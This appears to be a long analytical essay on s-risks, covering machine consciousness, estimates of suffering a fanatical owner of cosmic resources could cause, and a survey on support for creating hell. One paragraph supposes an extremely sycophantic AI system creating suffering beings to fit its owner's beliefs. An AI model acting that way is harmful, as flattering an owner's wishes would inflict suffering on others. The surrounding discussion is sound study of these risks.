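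The philosopher David Chalmers supported this conclusion in the 1990s with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. By the end the brain is entirely silicon. If it no longer feels anything, either the feeling vanished all at once when a particular neuron was replaced, or it faded gradually while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid pain. Chalmers finds both options very hard to believe and concludes that the feeling survives.

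The argument is powerful if such chips are possible, but a neuron does more than send electrical pulses. Carlsmith lists other kinds of signalling that might matter. Neurons release gases and other chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and their electric fields affect nearby neurons. Other brain cells, and even blood flow, may help process information. A chip that reproduced all of this might have to be close to a living cell.

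Writing an actual program is also much harder than making an argument about perfect replacement. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

The philosopher John Searle raised a more basic objection. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so he saw no reason why a simulation of pain should hurt. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

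Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. They need to show that suffering is more like adding than like rain, and neither side has found a way to test this.

Some objections apply only to certain kinds of machine. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts affect one another. On this theory, an ordinary digital computer feels next to nothing, even while perfectly simulating a human brain, but differently built hardware might feel a great deal. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, for example on a body's constant work to keep itself going. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current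 path, and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

Recent work on present-day systems leaves the question open. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that chatbots will persuade many users that they are conscious when they aren't, while conscious machines might be so alien that nobody would recognise their consciousness. *Initial Results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines a range of theories of consciousness in one statistical model. Its evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively.

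We can't learn much from this about a fanatic who controls galaxies. Chatbot makers aren't trying to build something that suffers, whereas a fanatic who wanted victims could search for a design that worked, for millions of years if necessary. The fanatic would need different hardware if Tononi is right, and something living if Seth is right. Either requirement would mean that victims took more resources or time to produce, but the margins above leave room for a very large increase. Digital minds would drop out of the argument only if nothing artificial could ever suffer, however it was built.

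A fanatical owner could also wrongly believe that their programs can suffer. They might then use entire galaxies trying to torment programs that feel nothing, which would be an enormous waste but not an s-risk.

Someone who gives digital suffering a 10% chance of being possible should see a 90% chance that the computers in the share contain no suffering and a 10% chance that they could contain the full estimated amount, rather than a certainty of a tenth as much. That probability is enough to support the claim that a small share *could* contain more suffering than all of the past, but not that it *would*.

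### The version without digital minds

Suppose that only biological creatures can suffer. A planet with eight billion prisoners, about the present population of Earth, would match the human baseline of 3 × 10^12 person-years in about 375 years. A thousand such planets would match it in under five months.

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a swarm of habitats that captured all of it would have enough sunlight for about two billion Earths. In online discussions of s-risks, rough estimates of the living space in such a swarm go as high as ten billion Earths. If the owner filled the habitats with wildlife as dense as Earth's, ten billion Earths' worth would match the past 480 million years of animal life in 18 days, and two billion Earths' worth would do so in less than three months.

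Building materials would probably run out first. A habitat needs a floor, soil, water and air. If these weighed ten tonnes per square metre, a planet with the mass of Earth would supply enough for habitats with about 1.2 million times Earth's surface area. Matching all animal suffering so far would then take 400 years, which is short compared with the lifetime of a star.

The owner of a 1% share wouldn't need swarms. If it held 10^19 stars, the low end of Ord's range, and one in a million had a planet that the owner could make as full of life as Earth, there would be 10^13 such planets. Together they would accumulate as many animal-years in 25 minutes as Earth has in its entire past. With only 1% of the Milky Way, the owner would have about 2,500 such planets and would match Earth's past total in less than 200,000 years.

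These wildlife figures have a large advantage over the digital ones. The same kinds of animal appear in both the past and future totals, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether mites feel anything or how much their lives should count. It requires only that some animals suffer, that someone can make other worlds habitable, and that life there is about as hard as life here. It doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power or a theory of machine consciousness.

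Wildlife would be an odd way for a fanatic to punish the wicked, however. The scenario better fits a worry that Tomasik raises in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. He fears that future people might spread life to other planets, or run simulations containing sentient animals, without thinking much about what the animals would go through. He argues that the suffering in nature today is small compared with what our advanced descendants could cause in this way. That suffering would be incidental or natural, and it could happen in any owner's share.

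For agential suffering, the relevant case is human or humanlike victims. Eight billion victims on each of the 10^13 planets would match all past human suffering in about a millisecond and all past arthropod suffering, at equal weight, in about 60,000 years. The biological version is many orders of magnitude slower than the digital one, but an owner who kept the planets for millions of years would still exceed every baseline in the table except the one for nematodes, which would take about 60 million years.

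### What counting years leaves out

Counting years ignores intensity, so a year with a mild backache counts the same as a year of continuous torture. This probably understates how bad the fanatic's share would be, since most past years contained much besides suffering, and someone who designed minds for punishment would leave out everything else. How much worse than ordinary misery such lives could be depends on the peak intensity of pain, which a later section covers.

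The animals could instead suffer more intensely than people. If a mite being eaten suffered a thousand times as intensely as a person being punished, each year of its suffering would count a thousand times as much. Nobody has offered a good reason to think so. Even if it were true, the table's 12,000 years would become 12 million, which would make little difference for a 1% share.

A computer can run a mind faster or slower than a living brain, so a calendar year might contain ten years of experience or a tenth of a year. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as many operations per second, so a star can power about the same number of experienced years at either speed. Dividing the experience among more minds doesn't change the total either. Torturing one person for fifty years and torturing fifty people for one year both come to fifty person-years. Many people would think the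 first case is worse because the victim has no relief and loses an entire life, while others would think the second is worse because it has more victims.

Counting years may miss most of the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik notes that a female dust mite lives at most 70 days and lays 60 to 100 eggs. In a stable population, all but two of the young die before they reproduce. An animal that hatches and starves within hours adds almost nothing to a total of animal-years, yet its death might be the worst thing that happens to it. If every mite and springtail in the soil bred at that rate, there would be around 200 early deaths a year for each adult. Counting each death as a full human year of suffering would multiply the arthropod baseline by about 200. One star would then need 2.4 million years to match that baseline.

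### Whether copies count

Copying is the easiest way to fill a computer with suffering minds. An owner could write one program for an hour of agony and run it 10^23 times, with every detail identical. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be 10^23 times as bad as running it once.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences. The opposing view is that they produce one between them, just as two copies of a novel contain one story. But in a large enough universe, almost any experience a person could have is probably already happening somewhere else. If duplicates added nothing, torturing someone here would do no harm as long as an exact copy was going through the same thing far away. Hardly anyone accepts that, so it seems each copy must count.

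Counting copies separately also has strange results. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on three computers and compare the answers to catch errors. If the calculation is a mind in pain, counting copies separately implies that this precaution triples the suffering, which isn't obvious.

Even if exact duplicates count only once, the fanatic could easily avoid making them. Running a single program over and over without changing it would fill the whole share with only one hour of agony, far less than humans have already suffered. But forty-two random bits are enough to label 3 × 10^12 different person-years, and an owner could use them to vary the victims' memories, surroundings or thoughts. Even if only substantial differences counted, a human brain has tens of billions of neurons and a vast number of possible states.

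Counting duplicate experiences only once would also reduce the total for past suffering. Few hours of human life are exact repeats, but mites and nematodes have far simpler nervous systems, and if their experiences repeat, 5 × 10^27 arthropod-years may contain far fewer distinct ones. The animal baseline would then be easier to exceed, provided that the owner's victims were varied. An owner who wanted to punish particular people for particular sins would give each victim a different life to answer for, but one who only wanted a large number of victims might not vary them.

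## Whether fanatics would hold a share and spend it on suffering

Stars and computers only make suffering on this scale possible. For it to happen, someone who wants it must own and keep these resources, and must not prefer to use them for something else.

### Counting fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates the present influence of fanatics by counting governments and by counting people. The three states it classifies as clearly fanatical produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. If states received galaxies in proportion to their economic output, these three would get about 100 million of Ord's 20 billion. Counting people gives a much larger share, with 500 million to a billion fanatics, or roughly 6 to 12% of humanity.

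Althaus and colleagues estimate the number of fanatics mainly from support for ideological violence. Someone who approves of killing for a cause is usually sure that the cause is right and hates the people it targets, so this attitude is a proxy for all three marks of fanaticism. They estimate that there are around 400 million Muslim fanatics, largely because a 2013 survey of 39 countries implied that 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam. They estimate 200 to 250 million Christian fanatics, including about 100 million in Africa who think that violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. They add 50 to 400 million extreme ethno-nationalists and 5 to 50 million radical communists and others on the far left, then adjust for overlap between the groups.

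Much of the survey data is 10 to 20 years old, and some of it doesn't directly measure fanaticism. For instance, the American evidence on Christians includes the 20% of adults who agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society, a belief that needn't involve violence. The authors found almost no usable data on ethno-nationalists, so their range for that group is very wide. As a check, they cite a Gallup estimate that 760 million adults think it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to kill civilians. That falls inside their overall range, but a person can believe it without having a fanatical ideology. People may also tell pollsters they approve of violence they would never commit, or hide their approval.

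Another objection is that the count measures the wrong source of danger. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that confident, seemingly rational worldviews, including liberal ones, can be just as deadly. The commenter cites the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Another commenter points to the Mongols, who conquered because they wanted an empire rather than because they thought their enemies were evil.

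Both commenters are right that people commit atrocities without being fanatics. Althaus and colleagues attribute 16% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to non-fanatical actors and 69% to fanatical ones. But an actor who kills to win a political struggle or gain territory has no obvious reason to continue after winning. One author makes this reply about the Mongols, asking why a pure conqueror would want anyone to suffer for ever.

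Which count matters depends on how people divide the universe. Under an equal split per person, a fanatic who lives in a liberal democracy gets two galaxies, like everyone else. If countries received the galaxies and decided by vote how to use them, the same person would probably be outvoted. If the builders of the most advanced AI took everything, today's fanatical states would most likely get nothing, because they would have to catch up, which the authors think is next to impossible.

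### Whether fanatics would keep their share

Fanatics have often lost, and liberal democracies now produce about 75% of the world's output. Fanatics have trouble finding allies because they tend to hate one another as well as everyone else. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Hitler broke their pact. Dogma also leads to bad decisions. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists it drove out went to work for its enemies. ISIS used fighters and money to hold Dabiq, a town of little military value, because of a prophecy that a final battle would take place there.

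These handicaps aren't always fatal. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite its inefficient economy, partly because it let its weapons scientists think freely and stole technology. Future regimes could also steal AI systems. New movements can grow very quickly, too. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Still, Althaus and colleagues think that fanaticism's prospects get worse the longer very advanced AI takes to develop.

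Poor reasoning and a lack of allies hurt an actor most while rivals are still competing. An owner with secure borders can be wrong about physics and still keep its share. Whether fanatics would hold a share then depends on how secure their borders would be, and how secure their control over their own people.

Protest has brought down many governments, but rarely the most extreme ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and only foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI could make rebellion even harder by letting a ruler monitor everyone at once, and a ruler who used machines for policing would no longer need loyal soldiers.

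Neighbours might be unable to intervene. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion a year, yet its weapons deter countries hundreds of times richer. If a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, even a weak owner could hold out. Neighbours might also be unwilling to intervene. They might think that each owner has a right to run its own territory, or worry about looking intolerant of another culture. Those who doubted that digital minds can feel anything would have even less reason to start a war over them.

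Several powers might well survive the arrival of very advanced AI. In January 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of this at 74%, up from about 50% in 2024. The forecast does not cover whether any of these powers would be fanatical.

The best evidence that fanaticism need not be permanent may come from China, where the Communist Party stayed in power after Mao but replaced his ideology with a pragmatic interest in growth. Fanaticism can end without anyone overthrowing the regime when the true believers die and their successors want other things. Althaus and colleagues worry that technology could prevent this. A dictator might live indefinitely, perhaps as a digital copy of his brain, or leave AI systems in charge with orders never to change the founding ideology.

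Prosperity might not help either. In a separate comment, Althaus suggests that when nobody needs a job and everything is plentiful, people will argue less about how to achieve shared goals and more about which goals are worth having. Fanatics are especially unlikely to compromise on that. It's a reasonable guess, but no government has lasted a ten-thousandth of the time it takes to reach a distant galaxy, so history is weak evidence about regimes that would have to last for billions of years.

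### The survey on eternal punishment

Fanatical regimes have tortured people systematically, as in the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. Torture helped these regimes extract information and frighten the population, but Althaus and colleagues think it was often more severe and widespread than those purposes required, which suggests that the torturers also thought their victims deserved it.

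On the other hand, these regimes usually killed their enemies in the end. In the Great Purge, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to treason they hadn't committed, and then executed them. A regime that valued suffering for its own sake would have kept them alive. But the expense of feeding and guarding prisoners may have been part of the reason for killing them, and advanced technology could make keeping victims alive very cheap.

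Althaus had suggested in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that fanatical retributivists may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer. The 2026 paper uses a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to estimate how many people want extreme punishment.

They analysed answers from only 1,084 participants, all of whom had passed two attention checks, given a plausible age and said that they had answered honestly. The survey asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives and, on a later page, what proportion deserve unbearable pain for ever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, because those answers contradicted each other.

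Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell didn't exist, or ceased to, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- The participant would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- The world should have such a system.

Agreement with one dramatic statement could mean very little, so the survey used a joint test. Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and indicated on a slider that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The table compares the results of the joint test with agreement alone.

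| Statement | Joint test: US, UK, Pakistan | Joint test: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreement alone: US, UK | Agreement alone: the other four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| I would create a system of endless pain | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter said that at least 7% does, which would be at least 560 million people.

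People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism and on several measures of fanaticism. The correlation with sadism was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37, and the highest was with the view that society should always follow the participant's own core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest, so there are probably many fanatics who would not create a hell and many other people who would.

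### How far to trust the answers

Random clicking can't explain the results. Someone who answered at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and would nearly always put the slider at 1% or more, but would choose "Forever" from the eleven duration options only one time in eleven. About 4% of random answers would therefore pass the joint test. People who always choose the most extreme option are a bigger worry. The rule about contradictions catches some of them, because a participant who dragged both sliders all the way to the right would have said that everyone deserves bliss and everyone deserves torment.

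The Pakistani results are the weakest. Only 13% of participants there met the criteria for inclusion, the lowest rate of the six countries. If each country supplied a similar number of participants, fewer than 70 Pakistanis remained, and about seven of them passed the joint test on creating hell. Of the Pakistanis included, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% did both and set the slider at 1% or more. The paper interprets this drop as a sign of inconsistent answering. But some of these answers may be consistent, because a person who wanted endless torment only for a few tyrants would have left the slider close to zero.

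Careless answers also distorted the Chinese data. A quarter of all the Chinese participants said that 58% or more of people deserve endless pain. Among those who passed the checks, the cutoff for the top quarter was 10%. The raw data contained so many careless answers that some probably passed the checks too. The higher rates in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey may therefore partly reflect less careful answers, and it would be rash to conclude that people there are crueller. However, the reported results were similar with both looser and stricter filters, though the 748 people who passed the strictest filter gave somewhat less punitive answers.

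Online participants aren't typical of their countries either. Among Americans recruited through one site, 39% were atheist or agnostic. The figure for another site was about 14%, which is closer to what representative surveys find.

Religious people who believe that hell already exists may agree with the statement about hell because they think hell is just, without any thought of creating one. The statement "I would create" such a system is closer to an intention, and slightly fewer people agreed with it. Even so, 7 to 23% of each country's sample passed the joint test on it.

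If the universe were split equally, the most worrying owners would be fanatics who also want eternal punishment. If fanatics are 6 to 12% of humanity and 11 to 25% of them want this, the group would own between 0.7% and 3% of the total. The true share is probably larger, since fanaticism and the wish for eternal punishment are somewhat correlated. Both estimates are shaky, and the survey measured attitudes, not plans. But on these numbers, it isn't an exaggeration to assume that people with this motive would hold a 1% share.

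### A punishment that needs almost no resources

A person can want eternal punishment without having any use for galaxies. Suppose that the owner of a share takes the survey's threshold literally and condemns 1% of the eight billion people now alive. That is 80 million people, a little less than the population of Germany. Suppose that their punishment lasts for ten billion years, about as long as a star like the Sun shines. The total is

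8 × 10^7 people × 10^10 years = 8 × 10^17 person-years.

All humans in history have lived about 3 × 10^12 years in total, so this one punishment would contain almost 300,000 times that many years of suffering.

The punishment would need very little power. At the efficiency of current AI chips, a brain-equivalent draws about 1,000 watts, so 80 million would draw 80 gigawatts, the output of about 80 large nuclear reactors. Perfect solar collectors covering 60 square kilometres near Earth's orbit would supply this. An owner with a single star would have several million billion times as much power.

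Whether the punishment exceeds the animal baselines depends on how much each animal counts. It would be about 16 times the total for land arthropods if they are weighted by brain volume. But if each arthropod counts a thousandth as much as a human, their past total is 5 × 10^24 years, about six million times the punishment. The total for vertebrates at equal weight is 5 × 10^23 years, more than 600,000 times the punishment. So a limited punishment is enough to support the historical reading for humans, but not for animals on most ways of counting them.

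The harm would also be tiny compared with the good that other owners could do. The average reachable galaxy emits as much light as five billion Suns, enough to run about 2 × 10^33 minds at the same chip efficiency. If those minds were flourishing, this one galaxy would contain more than 10^25 of them for every victim.

Aims like this are satiable, meaning a fixed amount of resources fulfils them, whereas someone with an insatiable aim always has a use for more. Most selfish desires look satiable on a cosmic scale. Althaus and colleagues guess that most people would be content with a galaxy or two, and some with a single solar system. Moral aims are more often insatiable. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible sees every unused galaxy as a loss. Althaus and colleagues fear that fanatics' aims are also insatiable, with "no punishment severe enough" to satisfy them.

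Punishment differs somewhat from happiness, however. On the usual understanding of retribution, a crime calls for a penalty, and once the criminal has suffered it, nothing more is due. It would have been better still if the crime had never happened, so a person who thinks this way has no reason to create new sinners to punish.

But someone who believed literally that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself might see each additional sinner in torment as an improvement, and could want to fill a galaxy with them. The survey doesn't distinguish between these two attitudes, because it measured what proportion of existing people respondents think deserve endless pain, not whether they think it would be good to create more people who deserve it.

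### What could make the aim grow

Fanatics often widen their definition of the enemy. Stalin executed fellow communists who followed Trotsky, and ISIS murdered Muslims it considered insufficiently pious. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions. They cite the Reign of Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution as examples.

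Widening the definition can't add much by itself, because the number of existing people is limited. Condemning all eight billion people instead of 1% would multiply the suffering by 100. If the owner could also recreate the dead and punish all 117 billion people ever born, the total over ten billion years would be about 1.2 × 10^21 person-years. That is still only about 1/400 of the vertebrate baseline, and the machines would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's power.

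The same contests could make punishments more severe. In a purity spiral, anyone who proposed merely executing the enemy might look like a traitor. Greater severity makes each year of punishment worse but doesn't add victims, so a mind's capacity for pain limits how much it can increase total suffering.

A growing population would make far more difference. Suppose a regime fills a 1% share with its own people, running on computers, and condemns one in a hundred of them as heretics or criminals. At current chip efficiency, the share could support about 4 × 10^41 minds, of whom 4 × 10^39 would be victims. Their total suffering would exceed even the equal-weight arthropod baseline in less than a thousandth of a second. Suffering would grow even if the regime didn't want more of it for its own sake, as long as the population kept growing and the regime kept condemning the same proportion of people.

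Some fanatical movements try hard to multiply. Nazi Germany promoted births through its Lebensborn programme, and Althaus and colleagues suggest that future fanatics might copy digital minds to outnumber their rivals, but also point out that fanatics could regard digital minds as abominations. A regime that refused to create any would grow much more slowly and have far fewer victims. And one that saw simulated people as soulless machines would have no reason to punish them.

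A movement could also impose suffering on its own followers. Some religious and political traditions see pain as purifying. The authors raise the possibility, which they call far-fetched, that a regime would make even its purest members suffer forever. This suffering would also grow with the population, and the regime wouldn't need enemies to inflict it on.

Ten billion years is a convenient limit for the calculation, but 19 to 25% of the samples in three countries passed a test that required them to choose endless pain. An owner who wanted the pain to be literally endless could save fuel for after the stars had burned out. Fusing the hydrogen in one planet like Jupiter would supply 80 gigawatts for more than 10^23 years. Over that time, even 80 million victims would accumulate over 10^30 person-years, which is more than the arthropod total at equal weight. An aim with a fixed list of victims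 can therefore still have no limit on duration. Few people who ticked "Forever" can have had anything like this in mind, and it is doubtful that any machine could run for so long.

### Whether anyone would act on it

Answers to hypothetical questions are poor evidence of what people would do, as Althaus and colleagues accept. They suggest that some participants, reading fast to earn more per hour, may have taken the question to be "Evil people: Yay or boo?" People can also enjoy the thought of revenge without wanting to carry it out. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists he would never want to act on it.

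The authors reply that advanced AI could narrow the gap between hypothetical wishes and real actions. If a machine asks its owner what they want and then does it, giving an order may take no more thought than filling in a survey. They compare this with the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who could bring themselves to drop a bomb but probably couldn't have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

That reply is strongest if one thoughtless order is enough and nobody can cancel it. Someone who imposes a punishment lasting billions of years has a very long time to relent or lose interest, and somebody else might persuade them to stop. The danger is greatest if the owner's first instruction is to build a system that nobody, including the owner, can switch off. The second statement in the survey comes close to describing this, since it refers to a system that causes pain "forever".

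Theology is another reason for doubt. In Christianity and Islam, God alone created hell and God alone judges, so a human who built a hell would be committing blasphemy. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one. Many believers also reject endless torment. Some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, and others believe that the souls of the wicked cease to exist. Sufism, one of Islam's oldest traditions, emphasises mercy.

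Somebody might misread a religious tradition, or distort it on purpose to justify their own cruelty. Believers have tried to make prophecies come true before, as ISIS did at Dabiq. A literal-minded owner of galaxies might try to build both the heaven and the hell that scripture describes. They would find encouragement in some texts. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, and in two sayings attributed to Muhammad, there are a hundred or a thousand damned for each person saved. Anyone who tried to reproduce either ratio while they kept adding people to paradise would have to spend nearly the whole share on hell.

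An AI system could even create such suffering without an explicit order. For example, an extremely sycophantic system might arrange the world to match whatever its owner believes. If the owner expected to watch the damned from paradise, the system would create suffering beings for the owner to watch. This seems much less likely than a deliberate order, partly because beings that only pretended to suffer would satisfy the owner just as well.

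Religion may not be the main source of the danger. Most people in both the Chinese and British samples were atheist or agnostic, yet people in both countries passed the joint test. Secular regimes have also run torture systems, and a future one could punish "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" without any religious justification.

A broader doubt, familiar from online discussions of s-risks, is that most of the scenarios people describe wouldn't produce optimised suffering, in which somebody deliberately arranges resources to cause as much suffering as possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this doubt on the forum LessWrong, where conflict was nearly the only cause that made sense to him.

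 He guessed that s-risks were about a hundred times less likely than extinction and similar catastrophes.

His comment came years before the survey, and Althaus and colleagues say that they too found the idea of technological hells extremely far-fetched before the survey made them less sure. The survey suggests a motive that doesn't depend on conflict, because a retributivist who has already won would still want to punish the losers. But it doesn't show that such a person would try to get the most suffering out of every star. The 80 million victims in the calculation above would suffer terribly, but tormenting them would use almost none of the share.

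Fanatics might also change their minds if they learned more. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group wise enough to build a superintelligent AI that did what they wanted might also be humble enough to let it correct their morals. Althaus and colleagues answer that the group could steal the technology without being that wise. They also doubt that more knowledge would help someone who most wants their existing beliefs to be true. A fanatic might want to become more devout and less open to doubt.

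The paper does allow that some fanatics might be persuaded. Many eventually reform, and one who is completely certain might agree to a fair investigation, expecting it to prove them right. Whether the investigation changed anything would depend on who ran it, and a fanatic with a galaxy could choose a human or machine adviser that already agreed with them.

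## Whether suffering is easier to produce than flourishing

An owner could use the same galaxy to create victims in agony or people leading wonderful lives. Whether the suffering in a fanatic's share could outweigh the good in the other shares depends partly on how much of each the same resources can produce. How much they can produce is a question of fact, separate from how much suffering matters morally.

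Suffering might be easier to produce than flourishing in four ways, each of which could be true without the others. A unit of pain might take less energy than a unit of pleasure. The worst possible hour of experience might be further from neutral than the best. Minds that suffer might be easier to design than minds that flourish. And more people might be trying to create suffering than happiness.

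### Energy per unit of experience

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) considered future computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using very little energy. He called hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and the equivalent for pain "dolorium". By default, he expected hedonium to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium produces units of pain, "by symmetry".

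If suffering and flourishing are equally easy to produce, a fanatic could get only as much pain out of a star as someone else could get pleasure. This assumption has some appeal as a first guess, because a processor uses the same energy to erase a bit whatever the bit represents, and nobody has found a reason why an unpleasant experience should take fewer steps to compute than a pleasant one.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that the claim is hard to assess because nobody has defined the units. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone defines a unit of each.

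One possible unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a feeling that the subject can detect. Knutsson doubts it would work for optimised machines. Suppose an engineer builds a program that can distinguish a million grades of mild itching. By this measure its worst itch is a million units of pain, though few people would think the program suffers more than a person with a broken leg.

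Shulman suggested using agents' choices to compare pain and pleasure. If a person is just willing to sit through an hour of toothache for two hours at a concert, the toothache and the concert can count as equal amounts. This works reasonably well within one mind, but hedonium and dolorium would be different minds, and neither would ever have the other's experiences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains that an agent's choices reveal the strength of a preference only relative to that agent's other preferences, so comparing two agents requires some further assumption.

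An engineer could try to get around this problem by building one mind that has both kinds of experience and letting it choose between them. But the mind's choices would reflect how the engineer designed it to choose. The engineer could make it accept a year of agony for a second of bliss, or refuse a second of agony for any amount of bliss.

Shulman also mentioned counting the neurons involved, or their digital equivalents. A human brain uses about the same power whatever the person is feeling, so an hour of misery takes about as much energy as an hour of joy. For humans, then, the ratio of D to H depends on how intense the misery and the joy are, which counting neurons doesn't measure.

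Researchers also disagree about whether pleasure and pain belong on one scale. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that they are opposite ends of a single dimension of experience, much like hot and cold. If so, they could be measured in common units. Adam Shriver draws on neuroscience in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* to argue that they aren't symmetrical in this way. Even if Moen is right, the scale might extend further in one direction than the other, and equally intense pleasure and pain might take different amounts of resources to produce.

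Knutsson also objects that "optimised" could mean several things, such as the best hardware that physics allows or the best that anyone is likely to build. The difference between these two is large for a fanatic. Someone who wants to punish the wicked wants sinners or traitors who remember what they did, not dolorium, which might be a vast number of tiny minds with no past and no idea why they are in pain. Similarly, most people who want a good future want families, friendships and things to do rather than hedonium. Both groups would probably produce far less suffering or happiness per joule than the maximum, and it's unclear which would fall further short.

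H = D is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who thinks the units make sense, but it is a guess. A true ratio of ten to one in either direction wouldn't contradict anything we know.

### Why pain seems stronger than pleasure

Most people can think of a pain far more intense than any pleasure they have ever had. Shulman's explanation is that the pleasure of orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury because an animal that dies loses far more potential offspring than it can gain from one sex act.

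Shulman and Bostrom develop this into a fuller argument. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to how strongly it drives behaviour, evolution should adjust feelings so that animals put about the right amount of effort into getting or avoiding things. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring. No meal or mating affects reproduction as much per second, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Evolution should therefore have made the pain of burning more intense per second than any pleasure.

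Evolution also limits the pleasures we do have. People stop enjoying food once they are full, and repeated pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance. An engineer could leave these limits out. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a designed mind could have pleasures that feel as good as the worst torments feel bad, and that bliss or misery far outside human experience might be possible. They consider whether a feeling reaches a natural maximum when it takes up all of a mind's attention, but they think a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of even the most intense feeling.

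The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (Magnus Vinding, 2022) questions each premise. Vinding raises, but isn't convinced by, an objection to the premise that losses outweigh gains in evolution, which is that a powerful man might have hundreds of children, while an average man who dies loses only a few. Having hundreds of children takes years of repeated effort, whereas a single accident can end a man's chance of having any more. He is surely right, and this premise is the strongest part of Shulman's case.

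His next, more serious objection is that animals may eat because hunger bothers them, not because eating is positively pleasant. If all motivation works this way, what we call pleasure is relief, and no state is better than one in which nothing bothers us. Some followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus held a similar view, that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If they were right, hedonium would be impossible. The best state any hardware could achieve would be perfect calm, and H would be zero.

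Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as a positive. But introspection is weak evidence when people disagree about what it shows. The theory fits hunger and itching well, but less well when somebody who is already content hears a good joke. Its defenders can reply that the person had some slight, unnoticed dissatisfaction all along, but then it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

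Nobody has a settled account of what pleasure and pain are each for. Brian Tomasik considers several explanations in *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness* and says he remains very confused. An animal could in principle learn from differences in pleasure alone, with a burn feeling merely less wonderful than a warm bath. If we don't know why animals didn't evolve that way, we should be careful about predicting what engineers could do.

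Vinding also argues that intense suffering might persist because it is useful. If it motivated animals well in the past, competition could favour it again among digital workers, even with advanced technology. This is a good reason to worry about incidental suffering in a crowded, competitive future. The argument applies less to an owner with secure borders, who can build minds for pleasure or punishment whether or not they could survive against rivals.

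The evolutionary argument implies that pain seeming stronger than pleasure to us is poor evidence that it must be stronger in every possible mind. It doesn't show that the two extremes are equal, just as knowing that a bathroom scale reads heavy doesn't tell you someone's true weight. Vinding points out that we are also far from having felt the worst possible suffering, and that it isn't clear which extreme most people have come closer to.

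H and D could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. As Knutsson notes, hardware optimised for the greatest total pleasure might produce an enormous number of mild pleasures and no intense ones. Intensity would matter to a fanatic who wanted severe punishments, and to anyone who thinks extreme suffering is morally different in kind from milder suffering.

### What people report about their own pain

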